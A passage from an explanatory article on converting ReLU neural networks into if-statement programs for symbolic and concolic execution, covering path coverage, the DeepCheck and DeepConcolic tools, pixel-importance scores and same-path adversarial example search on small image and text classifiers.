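# Converting neural networks into programs for symbolic coverage analysis

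## Neural networks as programs: branches, paths and coverage

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. No programmer writes the rules that the trained network follows, and reading its weights reveals very little about how it works. However, for one large family of networks, a translator can turn the trained network into ordinary code, made of sums and if-statements, that returns the same output for every input. Engineers can then analyse the network with methods developed for software.

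The family consists of networks built from piecewise linear units, especially the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Once such a network is written as code, symbolic execution can trace the routes through its if-statements, find which inputs take each route, and give the formula that the network computes there. Testers can also measure how thorough a set of test inputs is by counting the routes it exercises. Research groups have built systems on this idea since 2018.

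### Turning layers into if-statements

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers and never loops back. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The ReLU activation function, max(0, z), returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is "on" when its ReLU returns a positive number and "off" when it returns zero.

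Without activation functions, a network of any depth would compute a single linear formula, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. ("Linear" here allows a constant term, as it does in most of this literature.) The ReLUs let the formula change from one part of the input space to another.

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave the translation rule for their system DeepCheck in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*. The program works through the network one layer at a time. For each neuron, it computes the weighted sum of the inputs and adds the bias. If the result is positive, the program stores it as the neuron's output, and otherwise it stores zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Classifiers often end with a softmax function, which converts the scores to probabilities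 without changing their order, so DeepCheck's translation stops just before it.

*Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) derives the same translation from three smaller rules. Consecutive layers become consecutive blocks of code, the weighted sums of a layer become an assignment, and its activation functions become if-statements. The paper also explains why each neuron should have its own if-statement. A layer of n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, so a single case distinction over the whole layer would need 2ⁿ branches, whereas n separate if-statements need only two each. This makes the code far shorter but leaves the number of paths through it unchanged.

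The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three ReLUs, whose outputs are h1, h2 and h3:

- z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, and h1 = ReLU(z1)
- z2 = x1 − x2, and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- z3 = h1 + h2 + 1, and h3 = ReLU(z3)
- y = h3 − 2·h2

Its translated program, in Python, is:

```python
def network(x1, x2):
    # first layer
    z1 = x1 + x2 - 1
    z2 = x1 - x2
    if z1 > 0:
        h1 = z1
    else:
        h1 = 0
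    if z2 > 0:
        h2 = z2
    else:
        h2 = 0

    # second layer
    z3 = h1 + h2 + 1
    if z3 > 0:
        h3 = z3
    else:
        h3 = 0

    # output
    return h3 - 2 * h2
```

The last line reads h2 directly from the first layer, which is called a skip connection. A strictly layered version would pass h2 through another ReLU, which would not change its value because h2 is never negative.

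The output is the same whether the tests read "> 0" or "≥ 0" because, as Huybrechs (2025) points out in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, both branches give zero when z is exactly zero. The choice only determines which route a borderline input takes, and in the code above such an input counts as off. For the same reason, the output of a ReLU network never jumps when an input crosses from one route to another.

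Huybrechs works in the opposite direction, from programs to networks. For example, the larger of two numbers x and y is ReLU(x − y) + y. He used comparisons of this kind to construct a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly. It has 112 billion parameters, nearly all of them zero. ReLU networks can only compute continuous functions, so they cannot reproduce an if-statement whose two branches give different values at the boundary.

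Without rounding, the translated program would produce exactly the same outputs as the network. On a computer, the outputs can differ slightly if the two add the same terms in a different order, because this can change the rounding.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols in place of numbers, so that one run stands for a whole class of inputs. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, was among the first to describe it. His group at IBM had begun in 1973 to build EFFIGY, a symbolic execution system for programs in a simple language. He placed the method between testing, which checks a program on only a few sample inputs, and formal proof, which covers all inputs but was too laborious for routine use.

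During such a run, variables hold expressions over the input symbols. The engine also keeps a path condition, the list of constraints that an input must satisfy to follow the current route. The path condition starts as "true". At an if-statement, the engine checks whether the path condition already settles the test. If it does, the run continues down the only possible branch and the path condition does not change. If both branches remain possible, the run forks into two copies. One adds the test to its path condition, and the other adds the test's negation.

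In the example, the engine first stores the expressions x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2 in z1 and z2. Nothing yet limits the inputs, so the engine forks into two copies at the first if-statement. One copy records x1 + x2 > 1 and keeps h1 = x1 + x2 − 1, while the other records x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and sets h1 to zero. The second if-statement splits each copy again, according to whether x1 is greater than x2, so four copies reach the third if-statement.

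None of the four copies forks at h3, because h3 is on in all of them. In the copy where h1 and h2 are both on, z3 is (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x1 − x2) + 1 = 2·x1. Turning h3 off would require 2·x1 ≤ 0, but the path condition includes x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 > 0, which add up to 2·x1 > 1. With only h1 on, z3 is x1 + x2, which is above 1 under the path condition. With only h2 on, z3 is x1 − x2 + 1, which is also above 1. With both off, z3 is 1. A reader of the code can see this faster, because h1 and h2 are never negative and so h1 + h2 + 1 is at least 1.

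Three if-statements with two outcomes each give eight written paths, where a path is one sequence of branch outcomes. The four that turn h3 off are infeasible, meaning that no input follows them. The other four are feasible. Substituting the stored expressions into y = h3 − 2·h2 gives the formula on each:

| h1 | h2 | h3 | Path condition | Output y | An input on this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
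| on | on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | 2·x2 | A = (1, 0.8) |
| on | off | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 | C = (0.5, 1) |
| off | on | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | 1 − x1 + x2 | D = (0.5, 0) |
| off | off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 1 | B = (0, 0.5) |

On the first path, for instance, h3 is 2·x1 and 2·h2 is 2·x1 − 2·x2, so their difference is 2·x2. The table describes the network completely. It also shows that the third ReLU is redundant, which is not obvious from the weights. This ReLU never changes its input, so the whole network equals 1 + h1 − h2.

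A solver is a program that determines whether a path is feasible by finding values that satisfy the path's constraints or showing that none exist. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of the technique's uses in security, gives Z3 and CVC4 as examples. If the constraints have a solution, that solution is also a test input that makes the program being tested take exactly that path. Infeasible branches are common in ordinary software too. *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, a review of the field, reports that in experiments on medium-sized applications, often fewer than 20% of the input-dependent branches had two feasible sides.

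Translated networks suit the method unusually well. King warned that most programs have an infinite tree of executions, because a loop may run any number of times, and that even for modest languages no algorithm can always decide which branches of an if-statement are possible. A translated feed-forward network has no loops whose length depends on the input, so its tree is finite. Each of its tests compares a linear expression with zero. Schlüter and Nolte explain that the engine can multiply successive layers together as it goes, so it needs to store only one matrix and one vector of constants for the current values.

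*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) tracks the stored values and the path condition through a small network for the exclusive-or function. After the first layer, the two stored values are x1 − x2 and −x1 + x2, and the path condition is still "true". Taking the first ReLU as on adds x1 − x2 ≥ 0 to the path condition. Taking the second as off tightens this to x1 − x2 > 0 and replaces the second value with zero. The remaining difficulty is that the number of paths can double with each added ReLU.

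Gopinath and colleagues brought the technique to neural networks mainly because they considered the networks' internal behaviour "notoriously opaque" and wanted to describe it mathematically, using path conditions and symbolic expressions. They acknowledged that networks at first looked like poor candidates. The code that normally runs a network has no branching, many networks are too nonlinear for available solvers, and symbolic tools cannot handle large ones. Restricting attention to ReLU networks deals with the first two problems but excludes networks with smooth activation functions.

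Schlüter and Nolte compare symbolic execution with other explanation methods, such as the widely used LIME, which fits a simple linear model that approximates the network near one input. Symbolic execution also produces a linear formula, but this formula equals the network's output for every input that follows the path, and the path condition specifies which inputs those are. In the example, the formula 2·x2 is exact for every input with x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2.

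### Concolic execution

Exploring every branch from the start often takes too much computation. Concolic execution runs the program on a concrete input and records the symbolic constraints of the path that input takes. In *CUTE*, Sen, Marinov and Agha (2005) describe a concolic testing tool for C programs and explain the word as a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic". To find a new path, their tool negates one of the recorded constraints, uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the altered list, and runs the program again on that input.

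A concolic run of the example starting from A = (1, 0.8) records three constraints: x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 and 2·x1 > 0. Negating the third leaves a list with no solution, which confirms that h3 cannot be off on this path. Negating the second instead, and dropping the third, leaves x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2. A solver might return C = (0.5, 1), which takes the path with only h1 on. Trying to turn h3 off on that path also fails.

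The procedure then backs up to the first constraint and negates it. Suppose the solver returns D = (0.5, 0), which has only h2 on. The attempt to turn h3 off fails a third time. Negating x1 > x2 leads to the last path, with an input such as B = (0, 0.5). On this path z3 is a constant, so its test doesn't depend on the input and there is nothing to negate. Four runs and six calls to the solver have covered the whole network.

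A single concolic run is also useful because it gives the path condition and the formula for one input without any search. On a network with many ReLUs, an analyst may not be able to compute more than that.

### Linear regions

The on and off states of all the ReLUs for a given input form its activation pattern. Each ReLU becomes one if-statement in the translated program, so activation patterns and paths correspond one to one. Inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region, where the network computes a single linear formula. The regions never overlap, and together they fill the input space.

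In the example, the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four wedges, one for each path. A is in the right wedge, B in the left, C in the upper and D in the lower. Each wedge is convex, meaning that if two inputs take the same path, every input on the line segment between them takes it too. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that in every ReLU network, the inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex region.

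Hanin and Rolnick use "linear region" differently, reserving it for the pieces on which the function itself differs. They call the set of inputs with one pattern an "activation region". One linear region can contain several activation regions. For example, if a whole layer is off, changes in the earlier layers no longer affect the output.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. One of their examples is a network of six ReLUs that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from inputs x and y. It has seven regions if each activation pattern counts as one, and three under the definitions that give the lowest count. Symbolic execution distinguishes inputs by the branches they take, so the activation-pattern definition is the one that fits. Under that definition,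 the running example has four regions, each with its own formula.

### Neuron, branch and path coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, since a test suite cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs. Counting executed lines does not work as a measure for neural networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of fifteen networks, including image classifiers, steering models for cars and malware detectors. For every network, the ten inputs executed 100% of the Python code. This is because the usual implementation performs the same multiplications for every input, and only the numbers being multiplied differ.

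As a substitute, Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. With outputs rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each layer and a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. Coverage depends a good deal on the threshold. In the running example, input A gives h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0.2 and h3 = 2, so this single test covers all three neurons with a threshold of zero, but only two with a threshold of 0.75 applied to the raw values.

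Two older measures, branch coverage and path coverage, can be applied to the translated program. Branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes that the tests exercise, where each if-statement has two outcomes, taken and not taken. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero counts only half of these, because it ignores whether a ReLU is ever off. Path coverage is the share of feasible paths that the tests exercise, where a path is a complete set of branch outcomes. In DeepPath, another coverage method, "path" instead means a sequence of neurons running across the layers, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

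The three measures give very different verdicts on the same tests:

| Test suite | Neuron coverage (threshold 0) | Branch coverage | Path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| A, B | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

A alone gives full neuron coverage but tests only one of the four paths. Adding B, which turns off both h1 and h2, raises branch coverage to five of six outcomes. This is the maximum, because the sixth outcome, h3 being off, cannot occur. Two paths are still untested. Adding C and D tests them but doesn't change neuron or branch coverage, because both measures count each unit separately, whereas a path depends on the combination of units that are on and off.

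A high score on a weak coverage criterion can leave most of a network's behaviour untested, so a tester may miss a fault. Suppose that raising x1 must never lower the network's output. On the paths of A and B the formulas are 2·x2 and 1, so small changes to x1 around either test have no effect. With only h1 on, the output rises with x1. With only h2 on, the formula is 1 − x1 + x2, so raising x1 lowers the output. This is the only path that breaks the rule, and it is one of the two that the suite missed despite having the best attainable score on both of the weaker measures.

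Measuring single neurons more finely does not fix this problem. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) describes a variant called k-multisection neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. In the example, a test suite could reach every section of all three neurons, and so score 100%, using only inputs that turn on both h1 and h2 and therefore follow the same path.

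Path coverage is harder to compute. Running the tests shows which paths they took, but counting the feasible paths requires analyzing the program. In the example, only four of the eight written paths are feasible, so dividing by eight would cap the score at 50%. Full path coverage guarantees that some test has visited each linear region, but a tester still needs a requirement, such as the rule about x1, to judge whether the formula there is right.

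## DeepCheck: explaining one decision from one path

Gopinath and colleagues presented DeepCheck in 2018 and proposed three uses for a translated network: examining how much of it a set of tests covers, explaining individual decisions, and finding the pixels to which a decision is most sensitive. Their experiments test the last two but don't measure coverage. Two papers followed in 2019, also without coverage measurements. *Symbolic Execution for Attribution and Attack Synthesis in Neural Networks*, by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and colleagues, is a two-page summary. *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, adds a network that classifies text.

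DeepCheck analyses one path at a time, following the path that a chosen input takes. Even this is slow with ordinary concolic tools. Gopinath and colleagues warn that building a single path condition can take considerable time, and that a path condition with only one unknown can be hard for a modern solver to handle. The constraints themselves are simple, but the tools write them as long nested expressions that the solver must parse and simplify. DeepCheck avoids this by keeping every expression in its simplest form as the program runs.

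### Tracking coefficients along a path

DeepCheck runs the translated program on an ordinary input, such as an image. The program stores an array alongside each neuron's value, with one number per pixel: the coefficient of that pixel in the neuron's formula. A pixel's array has a 1 in that pixel's position and zeros elsewhere. At each neuron, the program adds up the incoming arrays with the same weights it uses for the incoming values. If the ReLU outputs zero, the program sets the array to zero.

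For the example network from the previous section and the input A = (1, 0.8), the procedure gives:

| Neuron | Value at A | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h2 | 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| h3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is the formula y = 2·x2, which full symbolic execution also found for this path.

Gopinath and colleagues also write each coefficient as a sum over the chains of connections that lead from a pixel to the output through active neurons only. Each chain contributes the product of its weights. In the example, three chains lead from x1 to y. The chain through h1 and h3 contributes 1, the chain through h2 and h3 contributes 1, and the chain that goes from h2 directly to y contributes −2. The total is zero, so x1 drops out of the formula even though it feeds two active neurons.

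The general formula in the 2018 paper has no constant term, and the 2019 extension adds one. The constant does not affect the ranking of pixels, but the formula is wrong without it. At D = (0.5, 0), where only h2 and h3 are on, the coefficients are −1 and 1 and the constant is 1. The network's output is 0.5, but the coefficients alone give −0.5.

### Three importance scores

Each label's score has its own formula. DeepCheck takes the one for the label that the network chose and ranks the pixels by one of three importance scores:

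- *co* is the coefficient with its sign. Raising a pixel with a high *co* raises the chosen label's score, for any input on the same path.
- *abs* is the absolute value of the coefficient. It measures how strongly the label's score responds to a change in the pixel, in either direction.
- *coi* is the coefficient multiplied by the pixel's value in this image. The *coi* values of all the pixels, plus the constant, add up to the label's score.

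At D, *co* is −1 for x1 and 1 for x2, and *abs* is 1 for both. *coi* is −0.5 for x1 and zero for x2, because x2 is zero at D. By the *coi* measure, x2 therefore contributes nothing to the current output, although raising it would change the output as fast as changing x1 would.

The experiments use MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network takes the 784 pixels as input and has four layers of ten neurons each. Gopinath and colleagues trained it on all 60,000 training images and report an accuracy of 92%. They acknowledge that this is below the state of the art and say they chose simple networks to keep the analysis manageable.

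On one image of a 3, pixel 742 ranks first under both *co* and *abs*, with a coefficient of about 1.14. Counting from zero at the top left, this pixel is in the second row from the bottom. It is not among the top pixels under *coi*, which are led by pixel 434, near the centre. When Gopinath and colleagues coloured in the top 5% and 10% of pixels on ten images, *coi* followed the shape of the digit most closely. They concluded that these pixels help explain the decision.

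The pictures are weak evidence for this conclusion. A black background pixel has the value zero, so its *coi* is zero whatever its coefficient, and only pixels in the digit can have positive scores. In the 2019 extension, Gopinath and colleagues concede that this makes the success of *coi* on MNIST "a little obvious".

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much such pictures depend on what a network has learned. They trained networks on images with shuffled labels until accuracy on that training set exceeded 95%. These networks had memorised arbitrary answers and could only guess on new images. A map of coefficient times pixel value for a handwritten 0 still showed the digit. Many values in the map had changed sign, but an analyst could have mistaken the outline for a legitimate explanation. Maps of the coefficients alone changed substantially,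 so *co* and *abs* are less exposed to this problem. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

### What symbolic execution adds to the gradient

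The gradient of an output is the list of its derivatives with respect to the inputs. On a single path the output is a linear formula, so its derivative with respect to a pixel is that pixel's coefficient. DeepCheck's array is therefore the gradient. Machine-learning libraries compute gradients with one forward and one backward pass through the network, without carrying 784 numbers through every neuron. Saliency maps also score pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, as *abs* does, and several older methods multiply the gradient by the input, as *coi* does.

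Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 extension that any gradient method could identify the important inputs. They say they use the coefficients because symbolic execution produces them anyway.

A gradient alone doesn't give the constant term or the path condition, which specifies where the formula holds, but an analyst can get both without symbolic execution. A few months before DeepCheck, *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) described OpenBox, which computes them by multiplying matrices. OpenBox records which neurons are on for an input, removes the others from the weight matrices, and multiplies the remaining weights into one linear formula. The same products give a set of linear inequalities equivalent to the path condition.

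Chu and colleagues also found that an exact formula can be hard to read. On images of coats and pullovers, their network's coefficients formed a cluttered pattern. They then trained a second network with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its coefficients clearly highlighted the collar of the coat and the shoulders of the pullover, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the first network.

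For a single path through a ReLU network, translating the network into a program is a convenient way to get results that matrix algebra also provides. DeepCheck's more distinctive step is to pass the path condition to a solver to find a new input.

### Searching for attacks on the same path

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network changes its answer. DeepCheck looks for adversarial examples that differ from an image in one or two pixels and follow the same path as the original. It makes the chosen pixels symbolic, fixes all the others at their original values, and gives the solver Z3 three groups of constraints:

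1. Every ReLU must stay in its original state.
2. Some other label must have the highest score.
3. The symbolic pixels must stay within the range allowed for pixel values.

If Z3 finds a solution, it supplies the pixel values for the attack. If there is none, DeepCheck moves on to the next pixel or pair.

Suppose the example network labels an input "high" when y is above 1.5 and "low" otherwise, and that both inputs must lie between 0 and 1. A has the output 1.6, so its label is "high". To attack x2, DeepCheck fixes x1 at 1. The path condition x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 becomes 0 < x2 < 1, and the output is 2·x2. The label changes if 2·x2 ≤ 1.5, so any x2 above 0 and up to 0.75 is a solution, such as lowering x2 from 0.8 to 0.7.

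With one unknown pixel, each constraint either sets a lower or upper limit on its value or does not involve it. A short program could compare these limits and answer the query without a general-purpose solver. With two unknown pixels, the constraints outline a polygon, and linear programming can handle them. The original Java version uses Z3, and the 2019 extension includes a Python version that uses a linear-programming library.

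Gopinath and colleagues call it surprising that attacks exist on the same path as a correctly classified image. They point out that earlier testing methods missed such attacks by looking for inputs that activate new neurons. A test suite with full path coverage may also miss them, because the original image already covers the path and a misclassified image on that path doesn't raise the coverage score.

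### Results on ten digits

The attack experiments used ten training images, one for each digit. All ten had at least one pixel that DeepCheck could change to produce a wrong label, and the number of such pixels ranged from 1 to 47. Gopinath and colleagues compared how many pixels they had to try before the first success, either scanning from the top left or following one of the importance scores:

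| Digit | Attackable pixels | Tries, scanning | Tries, *abs* | Tries, *co* | Tries, *coi* | Top *coi* pixels needed for a two-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 244 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 489 | 60 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 516 | 119 | 66 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 346 | 254 | 169 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 71 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 36 | 103 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 486 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
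| 7 | 47 | 156 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 211 | 142 | 86 | 19 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 240 | 169 | 98 | 13 | 2 |

*coi* never took more than 21 tries, and the first try worked for four images. These results are better evidence for the score than the coloured pictures are, because they show that changing the highly ranked pixels can change the answer.

But scanning is a poor baseline because it starts in the empty top rows of the image. Trying pixels in random order would find one of the 47 attackable pixels in the 7 after about 16 tries on average, compared with 156 for the scan. For the 3, which has only one attackable pixel, it would take about 390. *coi* beats random order on all ten images, but on some of them by much less than it appears to in the table.

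The ranking also misses many attackable pixels. For the 7, fewer than half of them are in the top 30% by *coi*. One likely reason is that *coi* uses only the formula for the current label. An attack succeeds when another label scores higher, so the difference between the two formulas matters, as does how much the pixel's value can change before the path changes. For example, a pixel with no effect on the score for 7 could still raise the score for 9.

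For two-pixel attacks, Gopinath and colleagues tested only 741 of the roughly 307,000 pairs in an image, those formed by the top 39 pixels by *coi*. They found between 48 and 651 successful pairs per image. For nine of the ten digits, the four highest-ranked pixels included a successful pair.

Many of these pairs follow from the one-pixel results. If one pixel is attackable alone, every pair that includes it succeeds, because the solver can leave the other pixel unchanged. The image of the 3 has one such pixel, which accounts for 38 of its 93 pairs. The top-ranked pixel of the 0 is also attackable alone, so the pair made of its top two pixels was bound to succeed. Allowing a second pixel shortened the search only for the digits 1, 3, 8 and 9. However, every image had between 10 and 186 pairs in which neither pixel was attackable alone.

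The 2019 extension compares DeepCheck with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that shifts many pixels at once in the directions given by the gradient. On the image of the 3, that method changed almost every pixel of the digit and the resulting image followed a very different path, while DeepCheck changed one pixel and left the path unchanged. Gopinath and colleagues suggest retraining a network on more inputs from the affected path, but they did not test this.

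### A sentiment network

The extension also applies DeepCheck to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network reads up to 30 words, each represented by an embedding, which is a list of 30 numbers. It has one convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at each position in the text, followed by one ordinary layer. It is 76% accurate.

Changing a single number in an embedding has no clear meaning, so Gopinath and colleagues rank whole words by adding up the scores of each word's 30 numbers. They make all the numbers of the top-ranked words symbolic and solve for values that change the label. The solution rarely matches a real word, so they substitute the nearest word in the vocabulary and run the network again. In one negative review, replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" made the network label the review positive.

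They compared this ranking with a random choice of words on eleven reviews. The ranking needed fewer replacements in seven reviews and more in the other four. On average, it replaced about 7 words, compared with about 14 for random choice. In one review it had to replace 17 words, more than half of the text the network can read. The network had already misclassified three of the eleven reviews, so changing its answer on those made it agree with the original label.

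Substituting real words can also move the input off the original path, because the solver's answer keeps every ReLU in its original state but the nearest real word may not. Gopinath and colleagues report that some solutions stopped working after the substitution, and they name changed activation patterns as one possible cause.

### What a failed search proves

An unsatisfiable query covers only the pixels that were symbolic, and only the values that keep the input on its original path. The 2019 extension is therefore too broad when it states that if the solver finds no solution, this is "a proof of the robustness of the network" to changes in the chosen number of inputs. The two-page summary is also too broad when it says that the tool can then guarantee that the network behaves as expected.

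In the example network, DeepCheck misses an attack that changes only x1. To attack x1 at A, it fixes x2 at 0.8. The path condition then requires x1 > 0.8, and the output is 1.6 throughout that range, so the query for an output of 1.5 or less is unsatisfiable. But lowering x1 to 0.5 moves the input onto the path with the formula x1 + x2, where the output falls to 1.3 and the label changes to "low".

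An existing method can close this gap for one pixel. Changing one pixel and fixing the rest moves the image along a straight line through the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds every point on a line where the network's formula changes. In the example, with x2 fixed at 0.8, the output is 1 for x1 up to 0.2, x1 + 0.8 for x1 between 0.2 and 0.8, and 1.6 for larger x1. Checking the ends of each piece is enough to find any change of label. ExactLine often took seconds on networks with over 60,000 units, so running it on 784 lines, one for each pixel of a small image, could determine the image's one-pixel robustness across all paths.

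As more pixels change, the number of combinations becomes the main obstacle. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves robustness against any change to up to five or six pixels. In a 28 × 28 image, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. The verifier encloses each ReLU between linear bounds that hold in both of its states, so it does not need to follow individual paths. From these bounds, it calculates a guaranteed minimum for the correct label's lead over the others. If the minimum is not positive, it divides the possible sets of pixels into smaller groups and repeats the calculation. It passes any cases still unresolved to an exact solver.

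Deng and colleagues tested five-pixel changes on 740 network-image pairs for which a prior search had found no attack. The networks had 384 to 4,504 neurons. With a limit of 30 minutes per pair, they proved robustness for 641 pairs. DeepCheck's wording implies this kind of guarantee. DeepCheck's positive results do not have the same problem, because each one is a concrete image that anyone can run through the network.

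### When a one-path explanation misleads

The same example shows a weakness in the importance scores. At A, the coefficient of x1 is zero, so *co*, *abs* and *coi* are all zero and x1 appears irrelevant. But lowering x1 from 1 to 0.5 changes y from 1.6 to 1.3. The coefficient is correct for small changes, but it describes only the formula at A, which stops applying once x1 falls to 0.8.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) gives a similar case with two ReLUs, one subtracted from the other. The second has the same weights as the first, except that many are set to zero. While both are on, the weights they share cancel, so the inputs those weights multiply seem not to matter. A small change that turns the second ReLU off brings those inputs back into the gradient, although the first ReLU's output has barely changed.

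Such changes of formula are common in trained networks. In networks with just ten hidden neurons, Chu and colleagues found that a test image and its nearest neighbour in the data had identical coefficients in only about half of the cases. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined the lines between ordinary images and versions altered by the fast gradient sign method. These lines crossed many linear pieces, more than lines in random directions did. Averaged along each line, the gradients differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. An explanation taken from the original path can therefore be badly wrong about the changes that make a network fail, and a search restricted to that path will not find those changes.

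*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports the same concern with a theoretical result. It examines whether the gradient at one input narrows down how a function behaves elsewhere. The gradient and one output value fully determine a linear function. But if the function also contains noise that makes the gradient arbitrary, the gradient provides no information about the function's predictions. The paper states that similar results hold for piecewise linear functions and suggests that gradients are informative only when the functions under consideration do not vary strongly.

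Another response is to describe the same input with more than one linear model. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds different linear models from different subsets of the hidden units and calls each subset a "path". It reports clearer and more consistent explanations than those from the methods it was compared with. These models differ from DeepCheck's formula, which always uses the full activation pattern.

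The path condition can prevent part of the misunderstanding. At A, it shows that with x2 at 0.8, the zero coefficient of x1 is valid only while x1 is above 0.8. DeepCheck has this information when it searches for attacks but omits it from its pixel rankings. OpenBox reports the region's boundaries together with the formula, after removing inequalities that do not affect the region's shape. On an image network, even the shortened list can be long, and each boundary is a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels.

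## DeepConcolic: generating tests to raise coverage

Unlike DeepCheck, which looks for inputs that stay on the path of the original image, DeepConcolic, a testing tool from the same year, looks for inputs that leave it. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treats coverage as a list of requirements, each of which at least one test must satisfy. Starting from as little as one image, the tool picks an unmet requirement and computes a new input that meets it.

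Sun and colleagues expected concolic testing to suit neural networks particularly well, because random testing rarely reaches unusual behaviour when an input has thousands of pixels, and because a network has too many paths for full symbolic execution.

### Constraints in place of source code

DeepConcolic never writes out a translated program. It encodes the network directly as a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities together with a linear quantity to minimise. Each neuron has two variables: u, its weighted sum before the ReLU, and v, its output afterwards. The tool runs the network on a chosen input, records which ReLUs are on, and writes these constraints:

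- For every neuron, u equals the weighted sum of the previous layer's v values plus the bias.
- For every neuron that is on, u ≥ 0 and v = u.
- For every neuron that is off, u < 0 and v = 0.

The first constraint corresponds to an assignment in the translated program, and the other two correspond to the branches of an if-statement. Together they are the path condition, with the intermediate values kept as variables. DeepCheck eliminates these values as it goes, whereas DeepConcolic leaves that work to the solver. (DeepConcolic counts a neuron at exactly zero as on, while the example program counts it as off.)

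### Coverage criteria as requirements

Each requirement is a formula stating that certain linear comparisons between neuron values hold for some input p, or for some pair of inputs p and q. A test suite satisfies the requirement if it contains such an input or pair. Coverage is the fraction of requirements that the suite satisfies. Checking a suite is fast, but Sun and colleagues note that deciding whether any suite could satisfy a given requirement is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

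With a threshold of zero, neuron coverage becomes one requirement per hidden neuron u, which is that some input p must give u(p) ≥ 0. Neuron boundary coverage has two requirements per neuron. Some input must raise u above an upper limit, and some input must lower it below a lower limit. If the limits are the extremes seen on the training data, the criterion requires values that the network never produced in training. In the example network, the largest value of z1 among the inputs A, B, C and D is 0.8, so (1, 1), where z1 is 1, would satisfy the upper requirement for h1.

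Both criteria consider neurons one at a time. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts a criterion from aviation to also capture how one layer affects the next. That criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), is required for the most critical avionics software. When a decision combines several true-or-false conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

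Their illustration is the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Four tests are enough:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 already make every condition and the decision both true and false, but they change all three conditions at once, so they do not show which one changed the decision. In three other pairs, the decision changes when only one condition does: the first condition in tests 2 and 3, the second in tests 3 and 4, and the third in tests 1 and 4.

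In the network version, a neuron plays the part of the decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. Sign-sign coverage has one requirement for each pair made up of a neuron i in one hidden layer and a neuron j in the next. Two inputs p and q satisfy the requirement if:

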